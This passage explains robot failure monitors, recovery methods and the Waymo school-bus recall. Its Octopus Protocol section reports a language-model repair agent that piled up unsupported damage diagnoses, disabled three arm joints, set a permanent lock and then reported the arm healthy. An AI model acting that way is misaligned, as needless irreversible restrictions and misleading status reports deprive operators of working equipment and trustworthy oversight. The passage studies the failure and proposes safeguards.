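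The results also depended heavily on the choice of model. The box and chair results come from GPT-4o and the cloth results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the cloth task, GPT-4o classed 95% of the successful runs as failures. Both models date from 2024, and later ones may be more consistent across tasks, but an operator would still have to test a model on the task before relying on it.

The two parts also differ in speed. For boxes of unfamiliar sizes in the first test, STAC raised an alarm after 14.7 seconds on average and the vision-language model after 21, in a task limited to 24 seconds. Agia ran the monitors on recordings, so the 14 seconds GPT-4o took on average to answer a query would presumably add to the delay. Agia argues that a lack of progress is less urgent than erratic movement, which can knock things over. That is reasonable for an arm that has stalled, but an alarm at 21 seconds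 leaves almost no time to finish the task.

### A threshold from successful runs

STAC's threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that turns past scores into a limit with a known error rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. Engineers collect *n* successful runs of the policy and record the final total *η* of each. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate *δ* and calculate

*m* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *δ*)⌉

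where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold *γ* is the *m*-th smallest of the *n* totals.

To see why this works, take a new successful run under the same conditions as the earlier ones. Nothing sets it apart from them, so if someone ranks all *n* + 1 totals, the new one is equally likely to take any place. It exceeds *γ* only if it lands in one of the top *n* + 1 − *m* places. Leaving ties aside,

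P(false alarm) = (*n* + 1 − *m*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *δ*

The total never decreases during a run, because no distance is negative. A run that crosses the threshold at any moment therefore also ends above it, so the limit on false alarms holds for the whole run.

Suppose a team has 20 successful runs and accepts false alarms on 10% of good runs. Then *m* = ⌈21 × 0.9⌉ = 19. If the three highest totals are 7.1, 7.4 and 9.2, the threshold is the 19th smallest total, 7.4. A new successful run has a 2/21, or 9.5%, chance of exceeding it. Suppose the successive distances in the robot's next run are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 1.9, 2.3 and 2.1. The total is 6.2 after six comparisons and 8.3 after seven. With a comparison every 0.8 seconds, the alarm goes off 5.6 seconds into the run.

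A stricter limit requires more runs. A rate of 5% requires at least 19, because with fewer the formula makes *m* larger than *n* and no recorded total is high enough. Agia calibrated the simulated tasks on 50 runs each but the chair task on only 10, using a nominal rate of 5% for both. With 10 runs, the guaranteed rate can't be lower than 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of runs a team might have collected. A team whose 20 runs are unusually smooth will set its threshold too low and not know it. In the example, about 7% of teams that followed the procedure correctly would have a true false-alarm rate above 20%.

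The threshold also depends on which runs are used for calibration. When Agia calibrated on human demonstrations instead of the policy's own runs, false alarms rose considerably, because a policy drifts into positions that the demonstrators never visited. Someone also has to discard runs in which the robot completed the task but did it badly. If the set includes a run where the robot closed the box but damaged a lid, the threshold will be too loose to catch damaged lids.

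The hardest condition to meet is that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Operators want a monitor largely for when conditions have changed, which the guarantee does not cover. Agia calibrated three other monitors the same way, all of which looked for observations unlike those in the calibration runs. With boxes of familiar sizes, their false-alarm rates were between 2% and 5%. With unfamiliar sizes, they raised an alarm on every successful run, because the policy could often close a box that looked new to the monitor. STAC's false-alarm rate rose only from 6% to 7%. This is good evidence for STAC on these boxes, but the proof does not imply this result. The proof also does not guarantee any rate of detecting failures, which would require recorded failures.

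### Learning from failed runs

An operator who has kept recordings of failures can train a classifier on them. One such classifier, SAFE (Gu and colleagues, 2025), reads the policy's internal features, the numbers inside the network from which it computes the next action. SAFE is used mainly with vision-language-action models, which are larger policies that follow written instructions across many tasks. It adds almost no time because the policy has already computed the features. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports 67 milliseconds per query for such a policy both with and without SAFE, compared with 224 milliseconds for STAC, which has to sample many plans.

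Training a classifier to detect failures is difficult because recordings usually show whether a run succeeded but don't mark when it went wrong. According to *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), SAFE labels every moment of a run with the outcome of the whole run. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, the correct grasp is also labeled a failure, so the classifier learns partly from mislabeled examples.

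Park and colleagues instead train on pairs of one failed and one successful run. Their network, Hide-and-Seek, gives each moment a failure score *s* between 0 and 1, and training minimizes

*L* = max(0, *c* − max *s*(failed) + max *s*(successful))

where *c* is a margin. With a margin of 1, a highest score of 0.7 in the failed run and 0.4 in the successful one, the loss is 0.7, so training pushes the first peak up and the second down. The formula leaves open where in the failed run the peak should be, and training can find the moments that set failed runs apart. A second term treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

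Park and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left without an alarm, on which a coin toss would score 0.5. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, with a policy called OpenVLA, Hide-and-Seek scored 0.852 on tasks it was trained on and 0.834 on tasks held back from training. The better of two versions of SAFE scored 0.823 and 0.775. SAFE's drop on new tasks was larger on a real arm that handled cubes, from 0.992 to 0.797, while Hide-and-Seek fell from 0.966 to 0.914. SAFE seems to have learned in part what failure looks like in particular tasks.

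STAC did poorly in these comparisons. Park and colleagues, using the policy π₀, measured a balanced accuracy of 0.619 on familiar tasks and 0.490 on new ones, and Liu and colleagues measured 0.578 on their own runs. Both tests put STAC at some disadvantage. Park and colleagues sampled 10 plans at a time and Liu and colleagues 32, whereas Agia had used 256 for the tasks with the most varied solutions, and neither team also ran the vision-language half of Sentinel. Still, both teams independently got results near chance (0.5), which suggests that STAC's success with small policies trained for one task may not carry over to large general ones.

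### Predicting the result of a proposed action

ReAP, the monitor that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, scores the proposed action as well as the scene, because a scene can look normal even when the next movement is about to spoil it. One of its two networks, the detector, turns the current camera images into a compact description and gives that description a risk score. The other, the predictor, takes the same description and the movements that the policy proposes, and predicts what the description will be after those movements. The detector's scoring step then rates the predicted description in the same way. ReAP raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

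Liu and colleagues also had only the outcome of each run to train on. They set the target to 0 throughout a successful run and raised it linearly from 0 to 1 over a failed one. The linear increase is crude, since few failures develop so evenly, but it keeps the target low in the first seconds of a failed run, when things usually look fine.

To check that the predictor really used the proposed movements, they replaced them with movements from another run of the same task. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665. They also counted which part caught what in 150 OpenVLA runs, half of them failures:

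| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts raised an alarm | 41 | 6 |
| Predictor only | 17 | 7 |
| Detector only | 4 | 8 |
| No alarm | 13 | 54 |

The predictor found 17 failures that the detector missed. In one recorded run, the gripper turned too far while grasping, and only the predictor raised an alarm. But together the two parts raised false alarms on 21 of 75 successful runs, or 28%, although the team had set each part to a nominal false-alarm rate of 15%. The combined rate can reach 30% even if each part stays within 15%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their way of choosing thresholds has no strict guarantee for a limited number of runs.

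### Early warnings and accurate ones

It is easy to warn early by raising an alarm on every run, so a warning time means little without a false-alarm rate beside it. Liu and colleagues combine the two in one score,

*B* = ½ [mean over failed runs of (1 − *t*/*T*) + share of successful runs without an alarm]

where *t* is the time of the first alarm and *T* the length of the run. A failure caught halfway through counts as 0.5 and a missed one as 0. A monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run scores 0.5, and so does one that never raises any.

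The table shows their results on LIBERO-10, averaged over five threshold settings. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the balanced accuracies and the numbers of failures caught. FIPER monitors for unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. STAC does not apply to OpenVLA, which produces one movement at a time and so has no overlapping plans.

| Policy | Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average first alarm (share of run) | *B* |
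|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 68% | 7% | 0.81 | 0.559 |
| OpenVLA | SAFE | 49% | 12% | 0.64 | 0.622 |
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | 27% | 0.33 | 0.701 |
| π₀ | STAC | 94% | 78% | 0.24 | 0.490 |
| π₀ | FIPER | 85% | 12% | 0.52 | 0.683 |
| π₀ | SAFE | 84% | 11% | 0.38 | 0.758 |
| π₀ | ReAP | 78% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.780 |

The average first alarm counts a missed failure as 1, the end of the run. STAC has the earliest alarms here but is of no use, because it raised them on nearly four out of five successful runs. ReAP has the best combined score for both policies. Compared with SAFE, it caught far more failures with OpenVLA but raised more than twice as many false alarms, while with π₀ it caught fewer failures and raised fewer than half as many false alarms. Whether ReAP is the better monitor for a given robot depends on how disruptive a false alarm is there, and *B* sets that in advance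 by giving both halves equal weight.

Changing how a monitor is trained, without changing what it observes, can make its warnings much earlier but less accurate. When Liu and colleagues trained SAFE on OpenVLA runs and labelled every moment of a failed run as a failure, its balanced accuracy was 0.797, but its first alarm came on average 92.5% of the way through the run, leaving little to save. When they instead used their own target, which rises over the course of a run, the first alarm came on average at 64%, and balanced accuracy fell to 0.687. The SAFE rows in the table come from this second version, so they understate how accurate SAFE can be when late warnings are acceptable.

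The choice of threshold has a similar effect. ReAP's scores rise and fall during a run, so Liu and colleagues vary the threshold over time. One method sets it separately at each moment, so that only a small share of successful runs exceeds it at that moment. But a run has many moments, so false alarms accumulate over the whole run. The other method finds each successful run's largest excess over the average score curve, scaled by how much scores normally vary at that point, and sets the entire threshold curve from those values. Each run then contributes one number, as with STAC. For the detector with OpenVLA, the first method gave an average first alarm at 15% of the run and a balanced accuracy of 0.618, while the second gave 45% and 0.744.

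A stricter test of an early alarm is whether it comes before the failure begins. Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model estimate from the recordings when each failure started. Among the OpenVLA failures that each monitor caught, ReAP's alarms came on average 8% of the run before that point, while SAFE's came 5% after it. The failed runs lasted 535 steps, so ReAP's average lead was about 43 steps. For OpenVLA, the predictor looked only one step ahead, and predicting the result of a single movement cannot explain a lead that long. ReAP may have detected early signs of trouble in the images. It also raised false alarms on 27% of good runs, so some of the early alarms may also have been luck.

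ReAP's advantage shrinks on tasks outside its training. On three LIBERO-10 tasks that Liu and colleagues held out of training, its balanced accuracy was 0.677, against 0.653 for SAFE, even though they set the thresholds using successful runs of those same tasks. On a real two-armed robot, with a separately trained monitor for each task and 40 test runs per task, ReAP scored 0.713 for folding a cloth (SAFE scored 0.688), 0.900 for stacking plates (0.892) and 0.800 for picking up cubes (0.681), though SAFE had the better combined score on the cloth. ReAP's alarms were only logged and the robot carried on, so the trials did not test whether acting on them would have saved the task.

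## Robot arms after the alarm: retrying, asking for help and retraining

Stopping a robot arm after an alarm does not always help. The arm may have been about to finish the task, or it may be too late to save the task. In *RESCUE* (2026), Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues judge monitors by what happens when someone acts on a monitor's alarms. They do this in simulation, where they can return to the same moment repeatedly and try different responses.

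### Whether to act on an alarm

While a policy attempts a task, their program saves the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps (a step is one small movement). Later it restores each saved state and tries each response from there at least four times, with slight random disturbances to the arm. One response is to let the policy continue. Another is a fixed recovery routine, in which the arm freezes, lowers and opens its gripper if it was gripping, and pulls back before the policy resumes control. A state counts as recoverable if, on a cautious estimate, at least half of such attempts would succeed in the time left.

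The main test used OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the OpenVLA policy, on simulated tasks with altered conditions such as sensor noise. The policy failed in 66 of 481 runs. Of these failed runs, 14 contained a recoverable state if the policy continued, compared with 33 if the arm used the routine. In 32 runs, neither response was good enough at any point. But when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened the policy by adding noise to its movements, the routine reduced the number of failed runs with a recoverable state from 51 of 87 to 41.

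The chance of recovery also ended early. In the 14 failed runs that the policy could still have saved by continuing, the last state from which it could recover came at a median of step 44 out of 220. Every monitor tested usually raised its alarm after that. An alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures, so this result is less bad than it sounds.

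A third response is to stop, put everything back and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate its value without simulating it. They set the cost of one reset at 1 and the cost of time so that a typical successful run costs 0.1. Stopping a doomed run saves time, while stopping a good run wastes a reset and a second attempt. The two balance when the false-alarm rate is

*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *ck*(*T* − *t*) / (*R* + *C*)

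As before, *p* is the failure rate and *c* is the catch rate. *k* is the cost of one step, *T* is the length of a failed run, and *t* is the step at which the alarm goes off. *R* is the cost of a reset minus the time saved by stopping a good run early, and *C* is the average cost of completing a task from a fresh start.

One of the monitors simply measures how long the gripper has stayed almost still. It caught 87.9% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, on average at step 133. With *p* = 0.137, *k* = 0.00103, *R* = 0.944 and *C* = 0.297,

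*f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.00103 × 87 / 1.241 ≈ 1%

The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%, although the team had tuned it for 5%. Resetting the arm at every alarm therefore raised the average effort per completed task, measured in resets, by 0.084, or 28%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would reduce effort only if it raised false alarms on fewer than about 3% of good runs. In this model, a failed run takes at most 220 steps, equivalent to 0.23 of a reset, so stopping it early saves little.

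Judging monitors this way nearly reverses their ranking by prediction accuracy. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested each monitor on five common measures of accuracy and timing, under up to four conditions, and counted how often it clearly passed. The table shows these counts alongside the extra cost of resetting OpenVLA-OFT at every alarm, compared with never stopping it.

| Monitor | Passes on accuracy and timing | Extra cost per completed task |
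|---|---|---|
| Classifier modelled on SAFE | 15 of 15 | 0.499 resets |
| Clock that stops the run at a fixed step | 14 of 20 | 0.004 resets |
| Time without movement | 13 of 20 | 0.084 resets |
| Jerkiness of the commands | 13 of 20 | 0.056 resets |

The classifier scored perfectly on the usual measures, but acting on its alarms did by far the most harm. It ranked runs well, but its false-alarm rate was 26.5% at a threshold meant to give 5%. Its test was harder than the simpler monitors' because it had not been trained on the test tasks. The clock, which uses no information about the robot, stopped runs at step 168 and did almost no harm. It passes so many accuracy tests because every failure in the data was a run that reached the 220-step limit, so a monitor can flag these failures just by counting steps.

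The real monitors passed on the usual measures in 61 of 75 cases across all test conditions, but resetting at every alarm was clearly better than never stopping in none of 15. Resetting did help in some conditions where failures were common. With a weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, acting on the SAFE-style classifier's alarms saved 0.043 resets per task. Starting the recovery routine at each alarm instead of resetting cut the overhead to between a third and a thirteenth of its size, but still did not produce a clear saving on the stronger policies.

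These results depend on weights that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose. Varying the weight on time from half to five times its original value did not make the stillness monitor's alarms worth acting on. But a failure in their model wastes only time. Where a failure could also cause damage or injury, an operator could reasonably accept far more false alarms.

### Backing up and trying again

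A response that is less disruptive than a reset can be worth using more often. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), Landeg and Tambe make the arm retrace its recent movement and then let the same policy try again, with its weights unchanged. A small added network uses the policy's internal features, as SAFE does, to estimate the probability that the run will fail. When the estimate passes a threshold, the arm starts backtracking.

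The arm reverses the movements it made, which may differ from the ones the policy commanded. If the policy commanded a downward movement of five centimetres and a table edge stopped the arm after two, reversing the command would lift the arm too far. The program also reverses the gripper's commands, so backing up past a grasp opens the gripper again. An object that the arm has knocked over, such as a cup, stays where it fell, and the arm may push it further on the way back.

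With one policy, the arm always retreats 50 steps. With the other two, it retreats until the estimated probability of failure has dropped far enough, within a minimum and maximum number of steps. The program then waits 50 steps before it can react again, and it allows at most three retreats per run. The table gives the results on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated multi-stage tasks.

| Policy | Trigger (probability of failure) | Length of one retreat | Success without | Success with | Reduction in failures |
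|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.97 | 50–150 steps | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 0.99 | 50 steps | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 0.90 | 25–100 steps | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

Landeg and Tambe used three of the five sets of runs behind these figures to choose the settings. On the other two sets, the gains for SmolVLA and π0-FAST stayed about the same, while the gain for π0.5 fell from 1.6 percentage points to 0.7.

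Retreating takes extra time. Three full retreats take up to 450 steps with SmolVLA, 300 with π0-FAST and 150 with π0.5, and the policy then has to repeat the part of the task that the arm has undone. Landeg and Tambe doubled the usual limit of 520 steps to 1,040 and counted the retreats against it. They gave the unassisted policies the same 1,040 steps, so the gains in the table are in addition to the 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points that extra time alone provided. An operator who can't allow the extra time should expect smaller gains.

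Retreating can also spoil a run that was going well. If the policy alone succeeds in a fraction *S* of runs and fails in a fraction *F*, and the method rescues a fraction *r* of the failures but ruins a fraction *b* of the successes, the success rate changes by *rF* − *bS*. On a set of easier tasks, π0.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time without help, so ruining 1% of those successes would cancel the benefit of rescuing every failure. The method made almost no difference on these tasks.

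The alarm threshold and the length of the retreat have to be set together. When Landeg and Tambe lowered the threshold for π0.5 to 0.90 and allowed retreats of up to 150 steps, the success rate on LIBERO-Long was 1.9 points below that of the unassisted policy. With the same threshold and a fixed retreat of 50 steps, it was 0.8 points above. Frequent long retreats probably used up the time the policy needed to finish, though the experiment does not rule out other explanations.

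All of these tests took place in simulation, which also made it possible to compare physically reversing the arm with restoring it instantly and exactly to its earlier state. On another set of tasks, reversing the arm raised SmolVLA's success rate by 2.8 percentage points, while restoring it raised the rate by 5.7. Restoring did better partly because it was more precise and partly because it saved time. On a real robot, friction and loose objects may make reversing even less exact.

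### Correction by a person

After a retreat, the policy tries again with the same weights. If the fault is in the policy, for example because it was never shown how to pick up a fallen cup, the second attempt may fail like the first. Retraining can remove the fault, but engineers first have to know which examples are missing or misleading. Agia traces a policy's successes and failures back to the training demonstrations that influenced them most, so engineers can decide which to keep.

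The usual remedy for missing examples is to collect them where the policy goes wrong. The reasoning behind it comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a policy has learned from an expert's demonstrations and makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step, as long as it is in situations the expert visited. A mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has learned nothing useful and may make a mistake at every remaining step. In a task of *T* steps there are *T* chances to go astray, and each can lead to as many as *T* mistakes, so the expected number is at most

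*T* × *ε* × *T* = *T*²*ε*

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, this worst case is 10 mistakes. If no mistake led to others, the expected number would be 0.1.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not solve the problem. Ross and colleagues trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a near-perfect player. The program often got stuck against obstacles because the player always jumped from a good distance and so never showed what to do when standing right against one. Adding more examples of the player's games did not help.

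DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) collects examples from the learner's own mistakes. The policy first trains on an expert's demonstrations of the task. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation that comes up. The policy trains again on all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track, a program trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off no matter how many laps it studied. A program trained with DAgger, using one lap of new data per round, stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

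DAgger's guarantee that mistakes grow in proportion to the length of the task, *T*, rather than to *T*², holds only if the expert could recover quickly from whatever the policy has done. The condition fails when a robot arm breaks a glass, because even the expert could not undo the damage.

A person also can't easily specify the right joint angles 50 times a second for an arm they aren't controlling. The policy π*0.6, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, therefore learns from a variant in which an operator watches the robot and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong. RECAP, the method described in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), combines these corrections with the robot's own practice.

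The robot repeatedly attempts a task, such as making an espresso, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. On some attempts an operator steps in. A second network, the value function, then learns from the recordings to predict how many steps remain before success, and to give situations that end in failure a very low value. It is used to judge each movement. If *n* steps pass and the predicted number of remaining steps falls from *V*₀ to *V*₁, the advantage of those steps is

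*A* = *V*₀ − *V*₁ − *n*

Suppose the value function predicts 200 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 120. The robot has used 50 steps to get 80 steps closer, so *A* = 30. If the robot instead spills the coffee grounds and the prediction rises to 260, *A* = −110.

The program labels each movement "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task and "negative" otherwise, then trains the policy on all the recordings with these labels attached. In use, the robot receives the label "positive" and produces movements like those that had this label in training. Failed attempts also help, because the policy learns to associate their bad movements with the "negative" label.

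The operator's corrections are always labelled "positive", whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues note that this assumes the operator always corrects well. They also acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task and that the quality of even experts' corrections varies. A person can show the robot how to avoid or recover from a large mistake, but is less able to make the robot slightly faster or smoother, so that improvement has to come from the robot's own practice.

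After each round, Amin and colleagues restart training from the original general-purpose model, using all the data for the task, rather than continue from the latest version. They found that this prevented drift over several rounds. It should also keep a regression in one round from passing directly into the next, though any round can still introduce a new one.

On physical robots, RECAP more than doubled successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and at least halved the failure rates. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These are strong results for tasks that last several minutes and involve liquids, cloth and cardboard. The model was trained on both corrections and practice, so the results do not show how much the operators' corrections contributed.

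*Physical AI* (2026), a review of robot learning, points out that working in rounds also lets a team validate each new version on the robot, the last step of the repair loop, before using it to collect more data. It recommends reporting how often people intervened and how many safety incidents occurred, along with the success rate. The success rate can rise without any improvement in the policy if operators rescue it more often.

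### A repair program that became a fault

RECAP relies on people to judge the attempts and decide when to step in. *Octopus Protocol* (Simeon, Wei and Fan, 2026) assigns much of the repair work to a language-model agent. The agent finds the devices attached to a computer, writes software to control them, and starts a server through which other programs can use them. A background program then has the agent check the system at regular intervals and repair any faults it finds.

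One of its first repairs restored a camera. The agent had installed a library for controlling the camera, but every camera tool then failed with an error saying that the library had no video-capture function. The system's formal checks had missed the problem because the installation had succeeded and the tools' definitions were valid. In its first check, the agent read the error in the log, identified the three affected tools and suspected a conflict between two builds of the library. It reinstalled the smaller build, which leaves out display functions, and restarted the server. The camera worked on the next call, 58 seconds after detection, without human help.

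The same design later disabled a small robot arm. Simeon and colleagues left the arm running unattended for 11 hours and 17 minutes, with a check every five minutes. After some quiet hours and a few repairs to the server, the agent detected that the motor in the elbow joint was hot. The reading was correct, and the agent's first response, limiting the motor's torque, was sensible. It then retuned the controller and forced the motor to rest between movements.

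Over the next two and a half hours, the agent made 19 such interventions. It kept tightening the limits and never loosened them. Its diagnosis grew from one hot joint to sheared gears, then to tiny fractures in the arm's structure and a risk of fire. It switched off three joints and set a permanent lock. For the last 87 minutes, it reported that the arm was healthy because it had disabled every joint that could have shown a fault.

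The data supported almost none of this. The motors report only position, load, voltage and temperature, which cannot show a fracture. A camera monitored the arm throughout, and its pictures confirmed none of the damage.

Simeon and colleagues trace the escalation to the agent's memory. To keep the input short, the background program passes on a rolling summary written by the agent in place of the full history of earlier checks. At each check, the agent reads the summary with the recent log and two camera pictures, then updates it. No step removes conclusions that have turned out to be wrong or unsupported. If the agent writes that a hot joint may have damaged gears, at the next check it reads this damage as part of the known history. A joint that is still warm then looks like further evidence of damage and seems to call for a stricter limit, which also goes into the summary. The camera pictures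 could have corrected this account, but the prompt gave them no priority over the agent's earlier text.

This resembles the mechanism Ross and colleagues described, in which a policy's mistake changes the situation it faces next. For the repair agent, though, its own description of the arm was enough to carry the mistake forward, even if the arm itself got no worse.

Simeon and colleagues propose four changes. Direct readings should override the summary, each claim should cite the reading behind it, claims should expire unless new evidence supports them, and a person should confirm any step that the agent cannot reverse. They have not implemented any of these. Human confirmation could have prevented the permanent lock, but without the other changes the person would still have read the false diagnosis. Making claims expire would address the cause more directly, as long as the agent did not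 count its own earlier text as new evidence.

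## Waymo and school buses: a fault introduced by a software update

A mistake in a software update for a driverless fleet can reach thousands of cars within weeks. This happened in 2025 at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. After an update changed how Waymo's cars predicted the movements of other road users, some cars stopped for school buses and then drove past them while the buses' lights were still flashing.

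American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign, called a stop arm, that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. In Texas, where most of the publicly documented cases occurred, drivers approaching a bus with these signals on must stop and remain stopped. Waymo explained the cause of the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December 2025 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The recall covers 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

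### One encounter before and after the update

Waymo's driving software moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. This rule had been in the software for some time without causing the fault. The release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

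Suppose a car meets a school bus coming the other way on an undivided street:

| Step | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Detects the bus, its lights and its stop arm | The same |
| First response | The car stops | The same |
| Prediction | The bus will stay where it is | The bus is about to move and needs the space |
| Check for obstruction | The car is not in the way | The car is in the way |
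| Action | The car waits until the arm folds in | The car drives past with the arm still out |

Waymo does not say what the new method predicted, so the wrong prediction in the table is only a plausible example. The obstruction check's wrong result is an error in the sense used earlier, and driving past the bus is the failure.

Each function could look correct by itself. Keeping out of a bus's way is sensible, and the new prediction method may have been more accurate on average than the old one. Engineers testing it by comparing its predictions with what other vehicles then did might have seen an occasional mistake about a stationary bus, with no consequences in that test. The mistake mattered only because another function acted on it. The resulting behaviour was a regression, since cars running the earlier software had not shown it.

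Repetition makes such mistakes more dangerous. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that a driving system often runs each of its modules hundreds or thousands of times in a single scenario. Suppose a car checks ten times a second whether it is in the way, and each check is wrong with probability *q*. If the bus stands for a minute, there are 600 checks. If the mistakes are independent and one is enough to set the car moving, the chance that the car leaves too early is

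*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)⁶⁰⁰

With one mistake in 10,000 checks, this is about 6%, and with one in 1,000 it is about 45%. Real mistakes are not independent, because successive checks look at nearly the same scene, and a well-designed system would not move based on a single check. Even so, a prediction method that is right 99.9% of the time can be too unreliable for this use.

### What Waymo's monitoring found and what others found

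Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September 2025. Its field monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded in. The car received no citation, and Waymo connected the event with the fault only later. In October, its engineers investigated an increase in how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm out, and found the cause.

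By then, people outside Waymo had noticed the problem. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station, WXIA-TV, aired video in September of a Waymo car driving around a school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. Its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident, the one in the media report, and none reported by the manufacturer. The car came out of a side street, stopped beside the bus, then drove around its front and along its other side, close to children who were getting off.

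This incident also happened on 22 September and may be the one Waymo calls its first known event. However, neither document links the two, and the descriptions differ slightly, with the car slowing to 5 mph in one and stopping in the other.

The Austin school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass them illegally, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). The district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and 20 November in its letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025)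 adds six cases reported by Atlanta's public schools since May.

Waymo attributed no collisions and only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Much of the difference between the number of citations and the number of recorded violations may be because police do not issue a citation for every violation, but some violations may also have had other causes. If the Atlanta cases began in May, an August software release cannot have caused the earliest ones. NHTSA also thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

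It is therefore unclear whether Waymo would have found the fault as quickly without outside reports. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), NHTSA told Waymo to explain how it had first learned of each incident. When the software wrongly classes the car as an obstruction, its rules call for driving on, so the car may not record an error. A camera on the bus can still record the car passing the stop arm.

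### Finding the cause and changing the software

Shaw and colleagues divide debugging into localising a fault, explaining how it leads to the failure, and repairing it. They found no earlier systematic review of debugging for driving systems. Several reviews cover testing, but testing only shows that something is wrong. Their study covers systems made of separate modules because engineers can inspect each stage. They expect debugging an end-to-end system, which is made up entirely of learned models, to be largely the same as analysing any other neural network. Waymo could explain its fault in two paragraphs because its software has recognisable functions for predicting and for keeping out of the way.

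Waymo does not describe how its engineers located the fault. Spectrum-based fault localisation, one of the standard techniques that Shaw and colleagues review, would have been of little use. It ranks code by whether it runs more often in failed tests than in passed ones, and the check for obstruction presumably runs in both. Delta debugging, which repeats a failed test with parts of the input removed, suits the problem better. An engineer could replay a recorded encounter without the traffic behind the car, then without any other priority vehicle, to see what makes the car leave. Running the same encounter with the old prediction method would show whether the update caused the fault.

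The replay would be less reliable once the car had moved, because moving changes what its sensors pick up and how other drivers respond. Shaw and colleagues describe this loop between the car and its surroundings as a central difficulty in debugging driving software.

Waymo changed its software's priorities so that moving out of another vehicle's way no longer takes precedence over staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. As Waymo describes it, the repair removes the effect of a wrong prediction but does not necessarily correct the prediction itself. Future prediction mistakes should therefore not set the car moving either, which is an advantage of this approach.

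The new priority could also cause problems where the old one was useful, such as when an ambulance needs to get past a car waiting for a school bus. Shaw and colleagues warn that automatically generated repairs can fit the available tests too closely and cause new faults in other scenarios. A patch written by engineers carries a similar risk, so its tests need to include the situations the original rule was written for. Waymo reports that the patch passed validation but does not describe the tests.

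| Date in 2025 | At Waymo | Outside Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Release with the new prediction method | |
| 22 September | Monitoring records the first known event | A car passes a school bus in Atlanta |
| 25 September | | First of the 12 citations |
| October | Engineers find the cause and write a change | NHTSA opens its investigation (17 October) |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to deploy the change early | |
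| 5–17 November | Cars receive the change in stages | Last of the 12 citations (14 November) |
| 20 November | | Austin's schools demand a halt at certain hours |
| 2 December | A safety board decides on a recall | |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report | |

Waymo sent out the change as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. It updated the last car 56 days after the first known event and 18 days after the decision to deploy. Updating the fleet in stages limits the damage if a repair contains a new fault, but leaves some cars with the old fault for longer.

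The recall put the defect and its remedy on public record. It did not change the cars, because Waymo owned all the affected ones and they already had the new software. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it. Eight days later, Waymo decided to file one. It had already begun to assess the risk on 30 October, so NHTSA's question may not have prompted the decision.

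### The demand to keep cars away from school buses

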